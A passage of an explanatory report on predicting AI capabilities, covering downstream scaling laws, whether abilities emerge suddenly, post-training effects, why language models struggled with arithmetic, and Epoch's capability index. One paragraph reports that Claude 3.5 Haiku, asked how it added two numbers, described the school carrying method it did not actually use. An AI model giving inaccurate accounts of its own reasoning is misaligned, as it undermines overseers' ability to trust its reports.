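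Their model has two parts. Let *S* be the list of a model's three factor values. Within family *f*,

*S* ≈ *θ*_f·log(*C*) + *ν*_f

so each factor rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The constants *θ*_f and *ν*_f describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. For any given task, one formula then covers every family:

ln(error / (1 − error)) ≈ *β*·*S* + *α*

The weights *β* measure how much each factor matters for the task, and *α* is a constant. This is another S-shaped curve, with ability in place of loss.

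Ruan and colleagues fitted the formulas to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version and predicted the performance of the other 30. To guard against tuning the method to suit the data, they also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions remained accurate. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of agents, which act over many steps, after being fitted to models that scored more than 10 points lower.

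Ruan and colleagues predicted a model's score on a hard test from the same model's scores on easier ones. To forecast when a future model will reach a given score on the hard test, a forecaster has to extrapolate the easier scores first. That works within a model family if the developer keeps training in the same way, but the equation can't predict the efficiency of the next family.

### How often the fits fail

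Reports of successful predictions can mislead if researchers report mainly the tasks with predictable scores. In a 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores change with loss. A simple formula fitted only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

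Some of these failures came from how people ran the tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another that offered more answer choices. BoolQ, a reading test, seemed to have no trend in one set of results because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A careful team could therefore do better than 39%, and Lourie and colleagues say their finding applies to current practice and may be overcome with better techniques. For now, forecasters have no reliable way to know beforehand which tasks will scale predictably.

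Scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this to the wrong options, because predicting the score also requires predicting how their probabilities change with scale. Suppose a smaller model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the most tempting wrong option 0.25, while a larger model gives them 0.35 and 0.40. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the smaller model did.

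*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), from Apple, predicts benchmark scores directly from training compute and finds a more regular relationship than earlier work did. It reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular benchmarks when the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed, and it gives an extended formula for when that ratio varies. The ratio varies considerably in practice. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while the two models whose scores Bhagia and colleagues predicted were trained on about 570 and 380.

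*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the rest of a model's accuracy curve, instead of using a simple formula. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. The lower error suggests that part of the unpredictability came from fitting the same shape of curve to every task. But the network needs the earlier part of the curve, so it should help least with a skill that has not yet begun to improve.

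### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Scores that stay near zero, or near the level of guessing, and then rise sharply are the hardest for any of these methods to predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It lists dozens of examples, including unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and GPT-3's arithmetic. Ganguli and colleagues had pointed to similar jumps earlier that year. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, every version of Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

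Experts can be misled when a score stays flat as models are scaled up. Wei and colleagues give the example of Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its creators suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, with about eight times the compute, and it beat chance.

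Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that sudden jumps in benchmark scores as models grow come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. That is about 3% at *p* = 0.5, 33% at 0.8, and 77% at 0.95, so the score rises about 25-fold while *p* less than doubles. The effect is stronger for longer answers.

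| Chance of each token being right | Five-token answer right | Fifty-token answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% |

Anyone who tested only the fifty-token version would see no progress until the model was nearly perfect on single tokens, and then a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but GPT-3's results had roughly this shape. When they rescored its arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, small models that had seemed to fail completely scored slightly above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. By choosing a strict enough metric, they produced sudden abilities in image models, where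 nobody had reported any.

Their account explains much of the evidence, but not all of it. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six emergent tasks kept improving in small models whose scores stayed near chance, but they added that this did not help anyone predict when the scores would rise. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers followed models through training and graded two exam benchmarks by the probability of the right answer, a smooth measure. Performance still rose sharply only after the loss had dropped below a certain level.

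*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives another reason for jumps, which is chance differences between training runs. Small models trained to add numbers, differing only in their random starting point, fell into a good cluster and a bad one, even on a continuous measure. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), notes that the average over many such models can rise gradually. A company that trains only one very expensive model could still be surprised by its result, even if the average is smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports jumps at the same moment in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. These models are tiny, so it is unclear how much of this applies to large ones.

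For forecasting, whether a jump in performance could have been predicted matters more than whether it is real. The most encouraging result comes from Ruan and colleagues, who studied four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. With enough models to fill in the gaps, they found that performance followed smooth S-shaped curves. They could often predict where scores would start to rise using only models that scored slightly above chance.

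But a smooth measure is useful only if it can be converted back into the result people want. In a word-unscrambling test, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that two smoother measures tracked the share of exactly right answers poorly. For one of them, the relationship was so noisy that even a precise forecast of the measure couldn't have been converted into that share. An alignment team that needs a working experiment has the same problem, because code with 95% of its lines correct may not run.

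### Post-training and reasoning at run time

The scaling laws above concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then apply post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools or solve problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. Two models with the same pretraining compute may therefore have quite different abilities.

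This mattered less when OpenAI made its GPT-4 forecasts. It compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of its exams and found the same average score. Since then, developers have built reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards steps that lead to good results. The models also use far more compute at run time.

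Giving a model more attempts can greatly raise its success rate without extra pretraining. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its tries, the tries are independent, and someone can tell when one works. At least one of ten tries would succeed 40% of the time, and at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. A hundred attempts would help much less on a fuzzy task, where nobody can reliably pick out the good try. A forecast from pretraining compute alone is therefore likely to err by different amounts for writing an experiment and for interpreting it, which is a fuzzier task.

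*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models performance as a function of both training compute and the relevant text the model receives with the question. It finds that adding more of this text helps only up to a point.

Researchers can sometimes predict how much a known technique will help stronger models. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step helped only models trained with more than about 10²³ operations. Ruan and colleagues, who had more models to compare, could predict the gain for stronger models from results on weaker ones. They could do this because the technique already existed. A scaling law has no term for techniques that developers invent after it is fitted, such as reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning for a law fitted in 2022. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores began to grow faster without faster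 growth in training compute, which looks like the effect of a technique that earlier scaling laws left out.

Adding newer models to the fit doesn't fully solve the problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites evidence that post-training on the tested tasks, or similar ones, makes scores look more predictable from compute but also mixes in an effect of release date. A clean curve may partly reflect developers preparing their models for the test, and that preparation may not improve performance on a research task that has no benchmark.

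### Skills that models barely show

Many research skills are near the bottom of the curve, where measurements provide the least information for fitting it. Suppose today's best model completes 1% of a difficult type of research task. If its success rate follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of compute, its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. Two possible values of that factor lead to very different forecasts.

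| Compute, relative to today's best model | Success rate, slow curve (odds × 7.4) | Success rate, fast curve (odds × 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 7% | 17% |
| 100 | 36% | 80% |

To choose between the curves, a researcher would look at the earlier model's results. On a test of 200 tasks, that model would be expected to solve 0.3 tasks on the slow curve and 0.1 on the fast one, so it would probably solve none either way. That result can't show whether a model trained with a hundred times more compute would still fail most of the time or usually succeed. Owen reached the same conclusion from his back-tests, in which performance was predictable only once models had made some progress. For the same reason, a run of zeros is weak evidence that a skill is far away.

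Researchers can improve on this for crisp tasks. They can run enough attempts to detect a success rate as low as 0.1%. They can also score each step of a task separately. If a model completes each of a project's five steps half the time, multiplying those rates gives a success rate of about 3% for the whole project, but forecasters can track the 50% scores on the steps. The 3% is a rough estimate. A model will do better if it notices and repeats failed steps, and worse if it can complete the steps it is given but can't decide what they should be.

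Bhagia and colleagues' task loss and OpenAI's pass rate can't be measured on fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what to study after a surprising result. The first requires the text of a correct answer, and the second requires a test that a program either passes or fails. A forecaster could instead use the general factor that Ruan and colleagues found, but would have to assume that research judgement rises with it. Their data can't show whether it does, because the factor comes mainly from exam questions, commonsense puzzles, school mathematics and short programs.

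## Why were language models good at translation and facts but bad at arithmetic?

A single measure of general ability would have been a poor guide to the language models of 2020 to 2023. They translated well and knew more trivia than most people, but failed at sums that any calculator gets right. Leike used these three skills to show how uneven a model's capabilities can be. In the same conversation, Filan qualified the arithmetic example by saying that GPT-4 was worse than people who could use pen and paper. Early models had to answer immediately, and most of the weakness went away once developers let them write out intermediate steps.

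### Translation

OpenAI did not train GPT-3, its 2020 model, specifically to translate, and about 93% of the words in the training data were English. GPT-3 still translated from Romanian into English about as well as the best system built for translation, scoring 39.5 against 39.9 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one on a scale of 0 to 100. From English into Romanian, it scored only 21.0 against 38.5, probably because its training data contained so little Romanian.

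Web text happens to include many translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found over 30 million pairs of translated passages in the training data of Google's PaLM, across at least 44 languages. A hotel's website, for example, might give its check-in rules in French and then in English. A model that uses the French to predict the English gets a lower loss, so training teaches it which phrases correspond. In the paper's small-scale experiments, this text substantially improved translation, though the effect shrank as the models grew.

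Translation also leaves room for variation and small errors. "The cat is sleeping on the sofa" and "The cat's asleep on the couch" are both good translations of the same French sentence. If a model picks a slightly odd word, the reader can usually still understand the sentence. Each phrase of the output depends largely on a nearby phrase of the input, so the work is mostly local. Contracts and drug labels leave less room for error, and a model that translates well on average may not be good enough for them.

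### Facts

GPT-3's knowledge of facts was good but patchy. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that, with a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the questions on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 68.0% for the best system trained specially for that test. On Natural Questions, which uses questions people had typed into Google, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, and the best specially trained system scored 44.5%.

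Recalling a fact takes little calculation, but the model must have stored the fact and be able to pick out the right one. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports how GPT-3-type models of different sizes answered when asked for the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones put most of the probability on George Washington for both questions, and only the largest answered both correctly.

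Language models answer questions about a fact much more accurately when it appears often in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. Because popular facts might also be easier for some other reason, the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of the documents. Its accuracy fell on the questions those documents would have helped with.

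A model can also store only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, trained models on invented biographies so that they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Storing which of 1,024 towns somebody was born in takes 10 bits, or about five parameters at the higher rate. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

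By that estimate GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had plenty of room for ordinary facts, though the true capacity may be lower because real web text is messier than invented biographies. It had trouble with facts it had seen too rarely to store, such as the birthplace of a minor official who appears on two web pages. Larger models do better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest ones, whereas giving the model a relevant document to read helped immediately.

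### How GPT-3 did at arithmetic

The scores below, again from *a survey on GPT-3*, are for the largest version of GPT-3. The prompt included example problems with their answers but no working.

| Task | No examples | A few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100.0% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 9.3% |
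| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |

A child who can add three-digit numbers by the school method can also add five-digit numbers, only more slowly. GPT-3's accuracy fell from 80% on three-digit addition to 9% on five-digit addition, so it was not using the school method.

Larger models did much better on the short sums. On two-digit addition with examples, every version with up to 6.7 billion parameters scored below 20%, while the 13-billion version got about half right and the 175-billion version got them all right. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* found that the loss on the correct answers improved much more smoothly, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of sudden jumps.

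### Why sums are hard to predict as text

Most sums never appear in the training text. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and 81 million ways to multiply two four-digit ones. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in its test and found only 17 of them. GPT-3 therefore got most of its 80% accuracy by some kind of calculation. But the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy on arithmetic was highly correlated with how often the input numbers occur in text, and that GPT-3 could add eight-digit numbers if they were ones people like to type, such as 12345678 and 87654321.

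The way these models split numbers into tokens makes arithmetic harder. GPT-3 splits numbers unpredictably, so one four-digit number may be a single token while the next is two. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The token 456 stands for 4,560 in the first number and 45,600 in the second. To add the two numbers, the model has to work out each token's place value before it can match up the columns. *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested sums of this length and found that GPT-3.5 did much better when commas grouped the digits from the right.

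Splitting numbers into single digits also helped. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes Calculon, a version of the much smaller GPT-2 trained on numbers split this way. Calculon did well on the four- and five-digit additions and subtractions that GPT-3 had failed at. It did not learn to multiply, so the way numbers are split into tokens cannot be the whole problem.

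Models also write numbers from the wrong end. Take 478 + 327, which people solve from the right:

1. 8 + 7 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
2. 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so write 8.

The sum of 478 and 327 is 805. A language model that gives only the answer has to write the 8 first. If the second number were 321 instead of 327, the answer would be 799, so changing the last digit of the question can change the first digit of the answer. The model therefore has to work out all the carries internally before it writes anything.

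A shortcut that ignores the units would still get the leading digit right most of the time. The units change that digit only when the tens digits add up to exactly 9, which happens in 10% of random sums, and the units also produce a carry, which happens in 45% of those. The shortcut therefore fails in about 4.5% of cases. Training penalises these failures only weakly, because they account for a tiny part of the loss on sums, and sums are a tiny part of the text.

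The model does a fixed amount of calculation to produce each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which are stages that each token's data passes through in order, and it uses all 96 whether the next token finishes a proverb or starts a 20-digit product. The school method of addition works one step after another, so a long enough sum needs more steps than the model has layers. A network could in principle avoid this limit by calculating many carries in parallel, as some computer chips do, but it would have to learn such a method from examples of text.

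Finally, a single wrong digit spoils a sum, whereas a translation with one word in twenty wrong is still useful.

### Why multiplication is harder than addition

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out what a model needs to calculate. Number the digits of *a* and *b* from the right, starting at 0. Then the *k*-th digit of the product, *c*ₖ, and the carry *r*ₖ are

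*s*ₖ = sum of all *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*

*c*ₖ = (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) mod 10

*r*ₖ = (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) divided by 10, rounded down

where "mod 10" means taking the last digit, and there is no carry into the units. For 47 × 86, *s*₀ is 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 4. Next, *s*₁ is 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80, and the carry makes it 84, giving a 4 and a carry of 8. Then *s*₂ is 4 × 8 = 32, which the carry makes 40, giving a 0 and a final 4. The product is 4,042.

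With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of these small products, and a mistake in any of them can make it wrong. Bai and colleagues trained a small two-layer model on 80,800 such problems. It got fewer than 1% of the answers completely right, but about 81% of the individual digits. It quickly learned the two digits on the right and the one on the left, then the third from the right, but never learned the other four. A 12-layer model did no better.

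The researchers had let the model write the digits from right to left, so the order of writing cannot explain the failure. The model was also large enough. They trained an identical one on examples that included the intermediate steps, then removed a few of those steps in each round until only the question and answer were left. It reached 100% accuracy without writing out any steps. They found that its first layer calculated products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions in the text, where the second layer could retrieve them as needed. A model of the kind that had failed reached 99% accuracy when they instead gave it an extra training signal, a running total for each column.

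The failure was therefore in how the model learned. Ordinary training left it stuck at a partial solution, and the loss did not guide it toward a better one. Greater scale may still help. Bai and colleagues mention that other researchers got a model with 2 billion parameters to 95%, though it stopped improving there.

Another group thinks the difficulty comes mostly from writing numbers in a line. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) lays the digits out on a two-dimensional grid, so that digits that need to interact can be neighbours. With this layout, a network with 321 parameters, trained to multiply binary numbers of at most 6 digits, got every tested product right for binary numbers of up to 4,096 digits. The network can't do anything else, so it can't replace a language model. Both results show that a small change in how a problem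 is presented can help more than a large increase in model size.

### What models do inside

Researchers have found that ordinary language models add by something between memory and a proper method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced the arithmetic of several models to many simple rules, each carried out by a few of the network's units. When the model worked out 226 − 68, for example, one unit became active because the answer lay between 150 and 180. Each rule makes answers in a certain range or pattern more likely, and the right answer is usually the one that fits the most rules. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that Google's Gemma-2-2b had not learned general rules for addition.

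*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, in the low nineties. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model did not describe this process and instead described the school method of carrying the 1, which appears often in its training text.

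The shortcuts can be very accurate on short sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 got 100% on simple additions and subtractions, with different parts of the network handling different digit positions. On harder problems, the shortcuts produce recognisable errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models that had to answer straight away. When one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, it still got whether the digit was odd or even right 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance.

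So that model usually had the size of the answer roughly right and some of the finer pattern, but not the exact digits. Bolton and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models represent numbers as combinations of waves, some slow enough to track size and some fast enough to track remainders. The odd-or-even effect was much weaker or absent in the other four models, so it may be peculiar to this one.

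Models also tend to favour answers that are probable as text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved along the alphabet by a fixed number of places. It got 51% right when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one, though the decoding procedure was the same. It was also much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. Favouring probable text mostly helps with translation, but it doesn't help with long multiplication, where the right answer looks no more likely than a great many wrong ones.

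### Writing out the steps

If the model writes out the three lines for 478 + 327 before it answers, each line needs only a sum of two digits and perhaps a carry. There are 200 such sums, and all of them appear many times in the training data. The model can read the carry from the text it has written instead of tracking it internally, and it gets another pass through all its layers for every token it writes. By the time it writes the leading 8 of the answer, it has already worked out the carry that digit depends on.

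Getting models to do arithmetic reliably by writing out the steps took some time. In MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, GPT-3 at first did no better with a prompt that laid out the steps than without one. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) describes a small model, DeBERTa, trained on worked additions of one to five digits. It got nearly all sums of those lengths right but none of the longer ones. A model probably needs to be reliable at the small steps before it can gain from writing them down, which would explain why Wei and colleagues saw step-by-step prompts help only fairly large models.

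Giving the model a calculator or letting it run code avoids the problem. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write a short program for each school word problem and let a computer run it. When they replaced the numbers in the problems with much larger ones, accuracy fell from 72% to about 61% with programs, but from 66% to less than 25% when the model did its own arithmetic in written steps. With programs, the model still mostly set up the right calculation, and the computer did the arithmetic.

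The third change was to train models with reinforcement learning on very large numbers of practice problems, which is possible because a computer can mark a sum. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) reported training an existing model this way, without showing it examples of human reasoning. The model's score on AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. In 2023, Leike told Filan about a related method at OpenAI, in which people graded each step of a solution. This gave the model more detailed feedback than marking only the final answer, but Leike thought it was unclear whether the method would compete in the long run.

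These methods didn't completely remove the models' bias toward probable text. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their cipher test on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% on the most probable sentences to 47% on the least probable.

### Long multiplication in 2026

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) compared ten language models on 31 October 2026, using 220 preregistered problems, 20 of each length. The larger models wrote out their reasoning, with up to 32,768 tokens per problem. They seem to have worked without code, since a program would not have made their mistakes on long sums. The table shows how many of the 20 problems at each length some of the models got right.

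| Model | 4-digit products | 20-digit products | 100-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no steps | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four models got all 120 products right, from two digits to twenty. Bai and colleagues had named GPT-4 and a 90-billion-parameter Llama as models that failed at four digits. Mohsenvand ran each problem only once, and 120 correct answers out of 120 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.5%. Even so, these models did far better than GPT-3, which got 29% of two-digit products right.

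The remaining errors look like slips in a long calculation. If Claude Opus 5.5 makes independent mistakes at a steady rate, 17 correct answers out of 20 on 1,000-digit sums means about one mistake in 6,000 columns. A person adding by hand would probably do worse. Gemini 4 Argon and the open models failed mostly because they ran out of tokens. The mistakes of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are a bigger problem for users, because their wrong answers looked just like correct ones.

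Small models are still bad at arithmetic when they answer straight away. Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and Gemma-4-E2B got 2.6%. Both models read numbers one digit at a time. Writing out the steps doesn't help every model. In Mohsenvand's test, Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the 220 problems without steps and only 3 with them, because it kept writing until it ran out of tokens.

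Mohsenvand then changed the method, training the same small model to do one column at a time. The model looked at just three cells of a sheet, while an ordinary program moved it from column to column and wrote down its digits. Only 2,446 views of the cells are possible. The original model got 12 right, while the trained one got them all right and then solved all 220 problems. Because each step depends only on those three cells, checking every view once proves that the model's steps will be right in a sum of any length. He also proved that, in general, no finite set of tests can guarantee this for models that read their own earlier steps, as reasoning models do. The improvement was narrow. When he trained the model further to decide when to use the sheet, it scored 5.8 points lower than the original on school word problems it had not seen.

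### From sums to research mathematics

While models were becoming reliable at long multiplication, they also went from failing the main test of very hard mathematics to mastering it. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems whose answers a computer can check. Tier 4 holds the hardest problems, which are meant to be research-level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September. The model then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

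The rise from 5% to 98% in 14 months is approximate because the two figures come from different sets of problems, but correcting some faulty problems cannot account for most of it. FrontierMath also doesn't directly test arithmetic, because Epoch lets models run code. A better comparison is with GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from the same company, which still got 3 of 100 long sums wrong a month later. People would find those sums easier than the FrontierMath problems. The result makes more sense if a model's accuracy depends more on the length of the working and the chance of a slip at each step than on how advanced the subject is.

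### What a forecaster could have known

A forecaster in 2020 who had only GPT-3's scores would have seen that the 13-billion-parameter version could do about half of two-digit additions and the 175-billion-parameter version could do most three-digit ones. If every tenfold increase in size added one digit, 20-digit sums would need a model 10¹⁷ times as large as GPT-3. That is a silly forecast to make from two points, but the data offered no better one. The trend for direct answers was real, and the weakness lasted for years while models grew. It then largely disappeared because developers stopped asking for direct answers.

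Scale still mattered, because the methods that fixed arithmetic did little for small models. Qwen3.5-0.8B shows that this is still true in 2026. But scaling laws can't be used to predict new methods, so a forecaster who treats a current weakness as permanent is assuming that nobody will invent a method that fixes it.

It would be just as risky to assume that every weakness will be fixed as arithmetic was. Arithmetic was unusually easy to fix because people had known the right procedure for centuries, a computer could do the work if the model couldn't, and developers could check as many practice answers as they liked. FrontierMath shares the last of these advantages, since a computer can check the answer to each problem. Choosing a research question for an alignment team has none of these advantages.

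## How uneven are today's models, and does scale even them out?

A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding too, but two skills can improve together while one stays far behind the other. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on an exam, and 2%, 4% and 6% on running a month-long project. Both tests put the models in the same order, so a single capability score would rank them perfectly, yet none of them could run the project. Real models look somewhat like this. They differ mostly in overall ability, and each is much better at some things than at others.

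### The case for one general ability

Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 scores lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so two benchmarks that cover both years will agree even if they measure quite different skills. Epoch also required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks, so chance can greatly affect how closely a pair appears to agree.

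Ruan and colleagues found a general factor that explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, which fits the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used newer models and a wider range of benchmarks, and its largest factor explained only about half of the variation. That factor still looks like general ability, because every benchmark counted positively towards it, and by similar amounts.

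The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this finding into a score. It combines 41 benchmarks, using a formula that Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out:

Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch fits all three to the real scores. It can compare models that share no benchmark by using other models that were tested on several. For example, if an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one, a third model tested on both shows how much harder the second benchmark is, so Epoch can place all three models on one scale.

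The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with *D* = 150 and *α* = 0.1, a model at 150 would score 50% and a model at 170 would score 88%. Models at 100 and 110 would score 0.7% and 2%, so that benchmark would barely distinguish them. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results to score a model.

The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI used records set through June 2026 to project a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. That is at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend line, though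 they caution that it is a single data point.

The index itself is also less steady than the trend line suggests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. In November the score was 169, a difference equal to two and a half months of progress. In between, Epoch had changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of most recent models by about one point. Barry (2026) introduced the new method in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. It lets Epoch compare models directly, and Epoch used it to estimate only a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

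### What the index hides

After removing general ability from its data, Epoch found a weaker pattern of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on this pattern did well at operating computers and acting over many steps, and badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch named the pattern "Claudiness".

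Epoch suggests two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one deep ability that improves every skill when it rises, or the skills may be largely separate and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch took Claudiness as slight evidence for separate skills, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

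The pattern has partly lasted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general scores would predict. Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. OpenAI's models tend to be stronger in mathematics than in software. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 in software.

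A six-point gap equals about five months of progress on the general index, so choosing between leading developers' models shifts a forecast by months. But these subject scores can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software over several years, because Epoch scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

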